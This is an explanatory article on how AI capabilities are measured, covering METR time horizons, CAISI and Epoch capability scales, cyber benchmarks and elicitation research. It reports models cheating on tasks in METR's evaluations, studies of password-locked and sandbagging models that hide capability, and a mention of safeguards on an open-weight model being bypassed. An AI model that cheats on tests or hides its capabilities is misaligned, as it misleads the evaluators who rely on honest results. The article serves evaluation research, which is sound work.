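| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how a few runs can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of ten 8-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers drop those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, the horizon is 5, 18 or 40 hours, respectively.

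None of the three rules gives the true figure. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have, because it did not have to try. Counting it as success credits the model with solving problems it avoided. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information about a strong model. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

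Averaging more runs would not have helped, since the model might cheat in those too. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, or to change the instructions, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. That makes cheating a little like a matrix effect, except that finding a hidden exploit is also a skill, and a worrying one for anyone concerned about cyberattacks, even though it isn't the skill the task was supposed to measure.

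### The update of November 2026

METR released a new version of the scale on November 20. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes a warning that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times, along with more open-ended ones. It also includes an additional capability index, the MCI, so the horizon is no longer METR's only summary of how strong a model is.

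*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is about a tenfold increase per year. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which is less than a fourfold increase per year.

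The results were much weaker on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A year ago, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems slightly inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness to METR's own staff. These ratings only rank models, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

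Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and all of METR's original tasks are of this kind. The time horizon may therefore track the kind of work at which models are improving fastest. Someone who reads "a work week" as a week of any professional's work will overestimate what the models can do.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are less messy than real work because they are self-contained and their instructions state what counts as success. METR found early on that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

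Time horizons also vary widely with the type of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 2 minutes at making coffee in the real world.

The method fails for some kinds of work. When OpenAI tested models on freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed, although price ought to be a decent proxy for the hours involved. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar problem with video-understanding tasks, where human time poorly predicted difficulty for AI. If success doesn't fall as human time rises, the curve has no clear 50% crossing, and the horizon means very little.

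Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap for real work inside AI companies. Naam converted leading models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons and compared these with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (around 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (around 9 minutes).

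The exact ratios deserve little weight because they depend on the conversion from the index, which adds its own error. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. If a quarter of the requests at a company are too vague or broken for anyone to fulfil, no model can reach 80% success at any task length. METR removes such tasks from its suite where it finds them.

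The direction of the gap is more convincing because other evidence supports it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models weaker on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

Just as a chemist would calibrate in the river water itself, researchers could time people on a company's own messy tasks and run the models on the same ones. This would give a horizon for that kind of work, which could be far shorter than METR's without either being wrong.

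### What a horizon shows about danger

The time horizon is most informative about dangers that depend on long stretches of unsupervised computer work. The clearest case is automating AI research, and cyberattacks are another. It is much less informative about whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, because METR's suite does not test that and a model's horizon in software can be a hundred times its horizon in another field.

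Even for AI research and cyberattacks, a horizon in hours doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability refers to exploits against hardened systems and doesn't mention human working time. To use the scale for a safety decision, a company would have to find out which horizon corresponds to that capability. Nobody has done this second calibration, which would relate hours to harm.

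If someone did, companies could use the trend to plan ahead. Suppose a company decided that it needed stronger safeguards once a model's horizon reached 160 hours, and its current model's horizon was estimated at 40 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the company would have about seven months to prepare. It would have only about three months if the estimate were too low by a factor of 2.3, and nearly a year if it were too high by the same factor.

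The 50% threshold is convenient to measure because the curve is steepest there, but it has no special connection with harm. An attacker who can try again may be satisfied with a much lower success rate, such as the 13% that the invented model achieved on 16-hour tasks. But GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more tries of the same kind would probably have helped little on those. An attacker who can choose among many targets has an easier time, because they can look for the ones that the model reliably breaks.

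METR bases its conclusions about risk on more than the horizon. It had no robust horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond existing ones. METR judged Mythos 5 likely unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success to focus on.

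METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 mainly using a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

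## CAISI's capability scale built from many pass/fail tasks

METR's scale depends on timing people as they do tasks, which becomes very expensive once the tasks take days. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, has a scale that doesn't require this. CAISI works out both the difficulty of each task and the capability of each model from which models pass which tasks.

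In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. On May 1, CAISI (2026) published the model's score on this scale, along with the scores of three US models.

| Model | Score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

Most of the data behind these numbers are plain passes and failures.

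### Estimating capability and difficulty together

The method is a form of item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian also used in their reanalysis of METR's data. CAISI treats AI models as students and the tasks in its benchmarks, or standard test sets, as exam questions. It chose the simplest version of the theory, the one-parameter model:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

Here p is the chance that a model passes a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The formula can also be written as

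ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ,

which has the same form as METR's curve, but with an estimated difficulty in place of human time.

The capabilities and difficulties are unknown at first, so a computer starts with guesses and adjusts them all until the observed passes and failures are as probable as possible. In the basic version of the method, the best fit makes the predicted number of passes equal the actual number for every model and every task. If a model passed 60 tasks but its estimated capability predicts 70, the computer lowers the estimate.

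Estimating everything together lets researchers compare models that took different tests. Suppose models A and B take a test whose questions are all equally hard. A gets 90% right and B gets 50%, so A's odds of success are nine times B's. A then takes a harder test alongside model C. A gets 20% and C gets 50%, so C's odds are four times A's. Under the formula, the ratio of two models' odds is the same on every task, so C's odds are 36 times B's (4 × 9), although B and C never took the same test.

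The May fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI chose to give equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same in mathematics, so giving mathematics more weight would probably have brought their overall scores closer together.

### What the points mean

The formula uses only the difference between a model's capability and a task's difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. The data therefore can't determine where zero should be. The unit is also a convention, and CAISI uses the one from chess ratings, in which a 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

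| Model's score minus task's difficulty | −800 | −400 | −200 | 0 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1% | 9% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 91% | 99% |

Differences between scores have a meaning, but ratios of scores do not. GPT-5.5's score is 58% higher than DeepSeek's only because of where CAISI put the zero, much as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The difference of 460 points implies that GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are

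10^(460/400) = 14

times DeepSeek's. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 11 to 18. DeepSeek's lead of 51 points over GPT-5.4 mini could be chance.

Fourteen times the odds of success can mean a large or small difference in success rate. If DeepSeek passes 1% of tasks at some level of difficulty, GPT-5.5 should pass about 12%, and if DeepSeek passes 50%, GPT-5.5 should pass 93%. These figures are best read as shares of tasks, because METR's data suggest that a model that fails a task once will usually fail it again.

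The spacing between AI models is valid only if the odds ratio between any two of them is the same on easy and hard tasks. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter model partly for its strong predictive performance. A formula that spaced the AI models badly should also predict their passes and failures badly, so predictive performance is a check on the spacing. The two analysts had no such check, because each could draw any rising curve through their scores.

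### Fourteen times the odds overall, five times on cyber tasks

CTF-Archive-Diamond, one of CAISI's cyber benchmarks, has 285 difficult hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them and DeepSeek solved 32%, which are odds of 2.45 and 0.47. The ratio of those odds is about 5, equivalent to a gap of about 290 points on CAISI's scale. The overall scores had implied an odds ratio of 14.

DeepSeek's 32% in cyber is partly an estimate. CAISI had the model's results for only some of the challenges and used item response theory to estimate its score on the full set. The figure is therefore a poor independent check on the scale, and it does not establish that DeepSeek is closer to GPT-5.5 in cyber than in other domains.

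The ratio would also shrink if the benchmark mixed easy and hard tasks, even if nothing were special about cyber. In this invented example, the stronger model's odds of passing each task are 14 times the weaker model's.

| | Easier half of the tasks | Harder half | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 58% | 6% | 32% |
| Stronger model | 95% | 47% | 71% |
| Ratio of odds | 14 | 14 | 5 |

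The last column reproduces the real percentages exactly. CAISI's other benchmarks also suggest that mixing explains much of the difference. None of the nine it tabulates gives a finite ratio above about 5. (GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on one maths test, so its odds there are infinite.) If the 14 were simply an average of wide gaps in some domains and narrow gaps in others, at least one domain should show a ratio above 14.

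To measure how good DeepSeek is at hacking, CAISI would therefore need to fit the results of individual cyber tasks separately. An overall score of 800 doesn't measure this, and comparing percentages on a cyber benchmark isn't enough either.

### A separate scale for cyber

CAISI did this two months later for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fitted one scale to all domains and another to cyber tasks alone. GLM-5.2 was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) on the overall scale and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) on the cyber scale.

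Someone who relied on the overall scale would therefore have matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to a model two months too old. The error is small, but it underestimates a dangerous ability. The two scales also have separate zero points, so subtracting a model's overall score from its cyber score does not show whether it is unusually good at hacking.

Even cyber capability may be too broad to measure with one number. The assessment used a second benchmark, ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software for running web code and scores how far it gets in exploiting them.

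| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but slightly behind on the hacking challenges, by a gap small enough to be noise. If a single scale captured both skills, a lead as large as the one on exploits should come with a lead on the hacking challenges too. A company worried about exploits would learn more from the exploit result in the first row than from a combined score.

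The scores also depend on elicitation. CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off to reduce refusals. For mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A drop of that size is large near the top of a test. For example, falling from 97% to 90% cuts the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 3.6, equivalent to about 220 points on those questions.

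### Later assessments

On July 23, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment placed Kimi K3 on the cyber scale using ExploitBench alone, and the model's score had a wider interval than the others.

Under the one-parameter formula, a task adds p(1 − p) to the precision of a model's score, where p is the model's chance of passing it. This contribution is largest at a 50% chance, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.03 at 97%. If the difficulties were known exactly, 285 pass/fail tasks at a 50% chance would fix a model's score to within about 40 points, while 41 such tasks would fix it to within about 106. With a 97% chance on each task, even 285 tasks would leave an error of about 118 points. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes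 the resulting trade-off, in which questions of widely varying difficulty cover a greater range of models but measure each one less precisely.

A model's score can also change between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one, a difference of nearly three times the standard error CAISI had given.

CAISI published an assessment of the next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, on September 17. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. By late October the centre had been renamed CAISSI and had begun to add tests in other fields. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a Scale AI test that should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

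### Two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Both sets of results may be correct, because they come from different benchmarks. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek on CAISI's scale. But the two models were within five percentage points of each other on six of the nine benchmarks CAISI tabulated, and DeepSeek was ahead on four of those six. Opus 4.6 led by 14 to 17 percentage points on the other three, which were the hacking challenges, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language.

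The puzzles and PortBench are not public, which helps to stop models from memorising the answers in training. But outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes or repeat the tests, so DeepSeek has no way to show that a test is unfair. When CAISI published its evaluation, it had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench.

Leaked questions are probably not the whole explanation. CAISI's later report describes the hacking challenges as public, and DeepSeek did badly on those too. On four of the six benchmarks where the models were close, both scored 90% or more, so those tests had little room to show a difference.

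CAISI's figure is more believable than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, but the stated error of ±28 points doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. If eight months of progress corresponds to 460 points, 28 points is about two weeks of progress, while changing the benchmarks moved the estimate by six months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

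Epoch AI publishes a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale. The index uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, while CAISI uses results on individual tasks. It also allows benchmarks to differ in slope (how quickly scores rise with capability). Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which carries the uncertainty in the data through to the results.

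Its zero and unit are also arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and its *FAQ* says it may revisit these values. Epoch AI also warns there that equal steps on the index may not correspond to equal steps in anything else people care about. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time, so the 20 points between the two reference models would correspond to about a sixteenfold increase.

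In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's scale, a gap Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5 and 460 points below GPT-5.5 on its own scale. So 8 points on Epoch AI's scale roughly equal 460 on CAISI's. But Epoch AI converts its gap into a lag of four months, and CAISI converts its gap into eight. These conversions depend on which earlier models each group compares with and how steadily those models improved.

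Other groups have measured the lag for cyber alone. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether models can build exploits.

| Source | Models behind | Domain | Lag in months |
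|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | about 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | about 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Every source finds a lag, but the estimates for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, range from two to eight months. The cyber estimates agree more closely, perhaps because the groups measure more similar things.

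### Reading a level off the curve

In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, describes how to turn passes and failures into a level of difficulty. Task designers first sort the tasks into difficulty levels. Testers then run each task several times and plot the success rate at each level. The model's capability is the level at which the curve falls to a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

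Under CAISI's formula, a model has a 10% chance of passing tasks 382 points harder than its own score. Scoring models at a 10% success rate instead of 50% would therefore raise every score by 382 points and leave the gaps between models unchanged. But real models' success rates can fall more or less steeply as tasks get harder, as in this invented example.

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
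|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 90% | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| Model B | 80% | 65% | 45% | 25% | 10% |

At a 50% success rate, A's level is slightly higher than B's (3.0 to 2.75), but at 10%, B's is a full level higher (5.0 to just under 4.0). An attacker who can choose among many targets would prefer B, so a low success rate makes sense for measuring dangerous capabilities.

The scale's weak point is its difficulty levels, which may show only which tasks are harder, not by how much, and even that order may be wrong for AI models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of questions on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the work, says that the question writers'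 difficulty labels had only a weak relationship to the estimated difficulty for the models. The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, or the labels may be wrong even for people.

CAISI avoids this problem by estimating difficulty from results, but "hard" then means only that few of the tested models passed the task.

### The same test or similar questions

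Keller and colleagues also distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have contained.

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test many times and always gets the same 70 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%, with no uncertainty. But it might score higher or lower on another 100 questions of the same kind. If the original questions were a random sample, the 95% interval for its generalised accuracy is about 61% to 79%, and running the same test again would not narrow it. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that one is better at such questions in general.

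Judging danger requires generalised accuracy, since an attacker isn't limited to the tasks in a benchmark. To estimate it, Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods closely related to item response theory. In the researchers' tests, these models gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averages, but they rely on more assumptions about the questions.

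The wider interval covers only similar tasks, meaning other hacking challenges like the ones in the test. It does not account for the uncertainty in using those challenges to predict how a model would do against a company's defended network.

### No point on the scale marks a level of harm

UK AISI and CAISI used a simulated company network called The Last Ones to try to make their testing more like real attacks. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm.

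A model's ExploitBench score doesn't show how often it achieves the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. Much of the credit is for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash, so a model could gain many points without ever achieving arbitrary code execution, or start achieving it often while gaining only a few. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

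An attack may also need several abilities at once. Irregular gives the example of AI agents that attack large corporate networks on their own. A model that can only write deceptive emails poses little risk of such an attack, but the risk changes dramatically if it also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving through a network. In an overall score, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, but this may not be true in a real attack. Irregular therefore uses a separate process, called threat modelling, to decide which capabilities are dangerous, rather than inferring this from the capability curve.

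Safeguards change how dangerous a model is without changing its capability. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and the same techniques did not work on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but people who run any open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards.

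CAISI's points show how models rank and how far apart they are on its scale. That scale is based only on test results, whereas METR at least uses an outside unit, human working time. Suppose experts agreed that 900 was the lowest cyber score at which a model could seriously help criminals. CAISI could then report that a new model was 400 points above that level, and so had ten times the odds of passing any given test task. But it could not say whether the model would do twice as much damage or a hundred times as much.

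## Models whose true capability is known in advance

METR and CAISI turn a model's passes and failures into a score, but some of the failures may come from the test setup rather than the model. Testers call this under-elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by the same amount as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on some tasks changing the elicitation mattered much more than changing the model version.

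A chemist who suspects that a procedure loses some of a substance can add a known amount and measure how much is recovered. Researchers cannot add a known amount of capability to an AI model, but they can run a similar test by taking a capability the model already has, training the model to show it only under a condition they control, and measuring how much of it an evaluation recovers.

### Password-locked models

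In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models, all far weaker than today's, to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is the model's known capability, and the score without it is the starting point. The researchers then tried to raise the score without using the password.

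Their main method was fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, in this case on worked examples of the task. The number of examples needed depended on the task.

| Task | Good examples needed | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Often one | Close to the planted level |
| Mathematics | Often one | Close to the planted level |
| Explaining mistakes in code | A few | Well short of the planted level |
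| Multiple-choice exam questions | A few hundred | Close to the planted level |

Multiple-choice questions probably took more examples because a single letter carries much less information than a page of working. The shortfall in explaining mistakes came from the examples, since it disappeared when the researchers used answers from the strong model they had copied to build the locked one.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues took the examples from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed the mediocre one but often stayed far below its planted level, however many examples they used. This seriously limits safety testing, because a new model may be better at a dangerous task than anyone who could write examples for it.

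Testers who can't write good answers can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise correct ones. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the planted capability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

### Recovering more than was hidden

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of testers five models. Two had hidden capability, worth at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, and three had none. The testers did not know which were which.

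Prompting was a poor way to recover the hidden capability. The testers tried worked examples in the prompt and 16 other sets of instructions. One of the models with hidden capability gained less from these than two ordinary models did.

Fine-tuning on one correct example recovered all of the hidden capability, and sometimes more. On a set of hacking challenges, the password raised one model's score by 13 points, but fine-tuning on a single example raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270%.

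A chemist who measured 270% would suspect contamination or a wrong label on the standard, and similar errors are possible here. The example may have taught the model something new. Or the password may not have brought out everything the model could do, in which case the hidden capability was worth more than 13 points. The score with the password is itself a test result, so the "known" capability of a locked model is a lower limit. The testers' method also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, so luck may have added a few points.

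Ordinary models, in which no capability had been hidden, also gained from the same treatment. Two of them improved by 10 points on one test each. Most of the models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and the example showed a winning sequence of moves. That score measures whether a model can copy the moves and is weak evidence of how well it plays.

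To interpret a gain, testers therefore need to know whether the training brought out a capability or taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can get identical scores before training. They differ in how much training it takes to raise the score. *Bits That Count* measures in bits the useful information that a model takes in during fine-tuning, and finds that bringing out a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it.

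*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes a related experiment that limits how many of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, training can change. Adjusting only 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it, and a logistic curve fitted the results. This curve shows how performance responds to elicitation effort in ordinary models that nobody had locked. But its upper end is the fully fine-tuned score, which could also fall short of the model's true capability.

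### Locked models may be easier to unlock

The main objection to these experiments, which Greenblatt and colleagues raise themselves, is that locked models may respond to elicitation differently from ordinary ones. A locked model may contain a simple switch that a little training can flip, while an ordinary model's unused capability may depend on context in much more complicated ways. The researchers had also trained their models to do the tasks well, so good answers may have been unusually easy to elicit. Chemists using standard addition have the same worry when the dye they add is in a different chemical form from the dye already in the river.

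*How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that training a model to have a known property can damage its other abilities. A damaged model is no longer a good guide to how capable, naturally trained models behave. Researchers can check for damage by comparing the altered model with the original, but earlier studies rarely tested whether altered models had kept their general chat ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested very small models, which had to apply a chain of simple functions to some numbers. They locked some of these models after training and trained others from scratch in the locked state, so that their lock was not a thin layer added at the end. The models locked from scratch needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still only a small number. This is mild reassurance that the larger models did not unlock easily just because their locks were added at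 the end. It also shows that recovery depends on how a capability came to be hidden, which makes it harder to use one recovery figure for all models.

Experiments on locked models are useful even if capability is easier to recover from them than from ordinary models. If a method recovers only 40% of the capability of a model that is easy to unlock, testers have good reason not to rely on it for an ordinary model. A method that recovers 100% has passed a necessary test, but it could still recover much less from ordinary models. Locked models are therefore more useful for identifying bad elicitation methods than for calculating how much to adjust the results of good ones.

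### Dividing a score by the recovery

Suppose a locked model completes 60% of a set of tasks with the password and almost none without it. A team that doesn't know the password does its best to elicit the capability and measures 45%. The team has therefore recovered 45/60, or 75%, of the capability. It then tests a new model in the same way and measures 30%. Dividing 30% by 0.75 gives an estimated true capability of 40%.

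This correction is right if the team's methods lose a quarter of the successes at every level of capability, with both the new model and the locked one. Some kinds of failure could behave like this. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists incidental failures that lower scores without reflecting the capability under test. An AI agent may meet a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block bots), reach a limit on requests, or get stuck on a badly built interface. If one run in four ended this way regardless of the model or the task, every measured success rate would be three quarters of the true one.

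The team's methods might instead lower every model's score by 15 points, or cut every model's odds of success by the same factor. Both patterns also turn 60% into 45%.

| Measured score | True score if a quarter of successes are lost | True score if 15 points are lost | True score if the odds fall by a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 12% | 24% | 15% |
| 30% | 40% | 45% | 44% |
| 45% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
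| 80% | 107% | 95% | 88% |

The three patterns agree at 45% because that is where the team had a standard. Elsewhere they differ, and dividing a score of 80% by 0.75 gives about 107%, which is impossible. To find out which pattern is right, the team would need several locked models rather than one, with planted levels of, say, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, just as the chemist used six dye standards to show that the response was a straight line.

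The recovery figure is also noisy. If the 60% and the 45% each came from a separate set of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the recovery would run from about 57% to 98%. The corrected score of 40% could then be from 31% to 52%, before allowing for error in the new model's own result. Running the locked model on the same tasks with and without the password would narrow the range.

Even a precise recovery figure may not transfer from one model to another. Taylor and colleagues found that different ordinary models responded to different prompts, so a reference model's response was a misleading guide to the others. This resembles a matrix effect in chemical analysis, where the other substances in a sample change the measurement.

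A recovery factor cannot correct a score of zero. If the new model fails every task, dividing its score by 0.75 still gives zero, even though the model may have the capability and the team may have failed to bring it out.

Removing the cause of a loss is usually better than correcting for it afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues recommend letting a person step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the capability being tested. In their first trial, an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention because it forgot where some login credentials were stored. That looks more like a weakness of the agent than an outside obstacle, so the helper arguably supplied a small part of the capability.

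The trial shows that the agent could do the task, but not how often it would succeed. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still have succeeded on its single attempt.

### More computing, higher scores

Evaluators usually limit a model's computing budget by capping the tokens it can read and write during an attempt. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens needed to solve a software or hacking task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A cap therefore prevents success on the longest tasks first. No model that UK AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its 20-hour simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have had a recovery of zero on that task, whatever its recovery on short ones.

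McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores rise with the compute budget in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five times on each task, with and without telling them whether their answers were right, and let them resubmit. Subtracting the average gains from the final scores shows how much of the larger-budget score the models would have reached with the usual budget.

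| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Score at usual budget | Score at larger budget | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 30% | 42% | 72% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 51% | 63% | 81% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 64% | 66% | 98% |
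| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 67% | 67% | over 99% |

The first two gains varied a lot from model to model, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. Newer models also tended to gain more from large budgets, so a recovery figure measured on last year's model would probably be too small for this year's.

The larger budget only approximates the model's full capability. On UK AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. The average run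 at the 50-million limit cost around $10, but a good estimate needs several runs on each of many tasks.

The token budget changes time horizons even more. For the best models, UK AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so testing with a small budget underestimates both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

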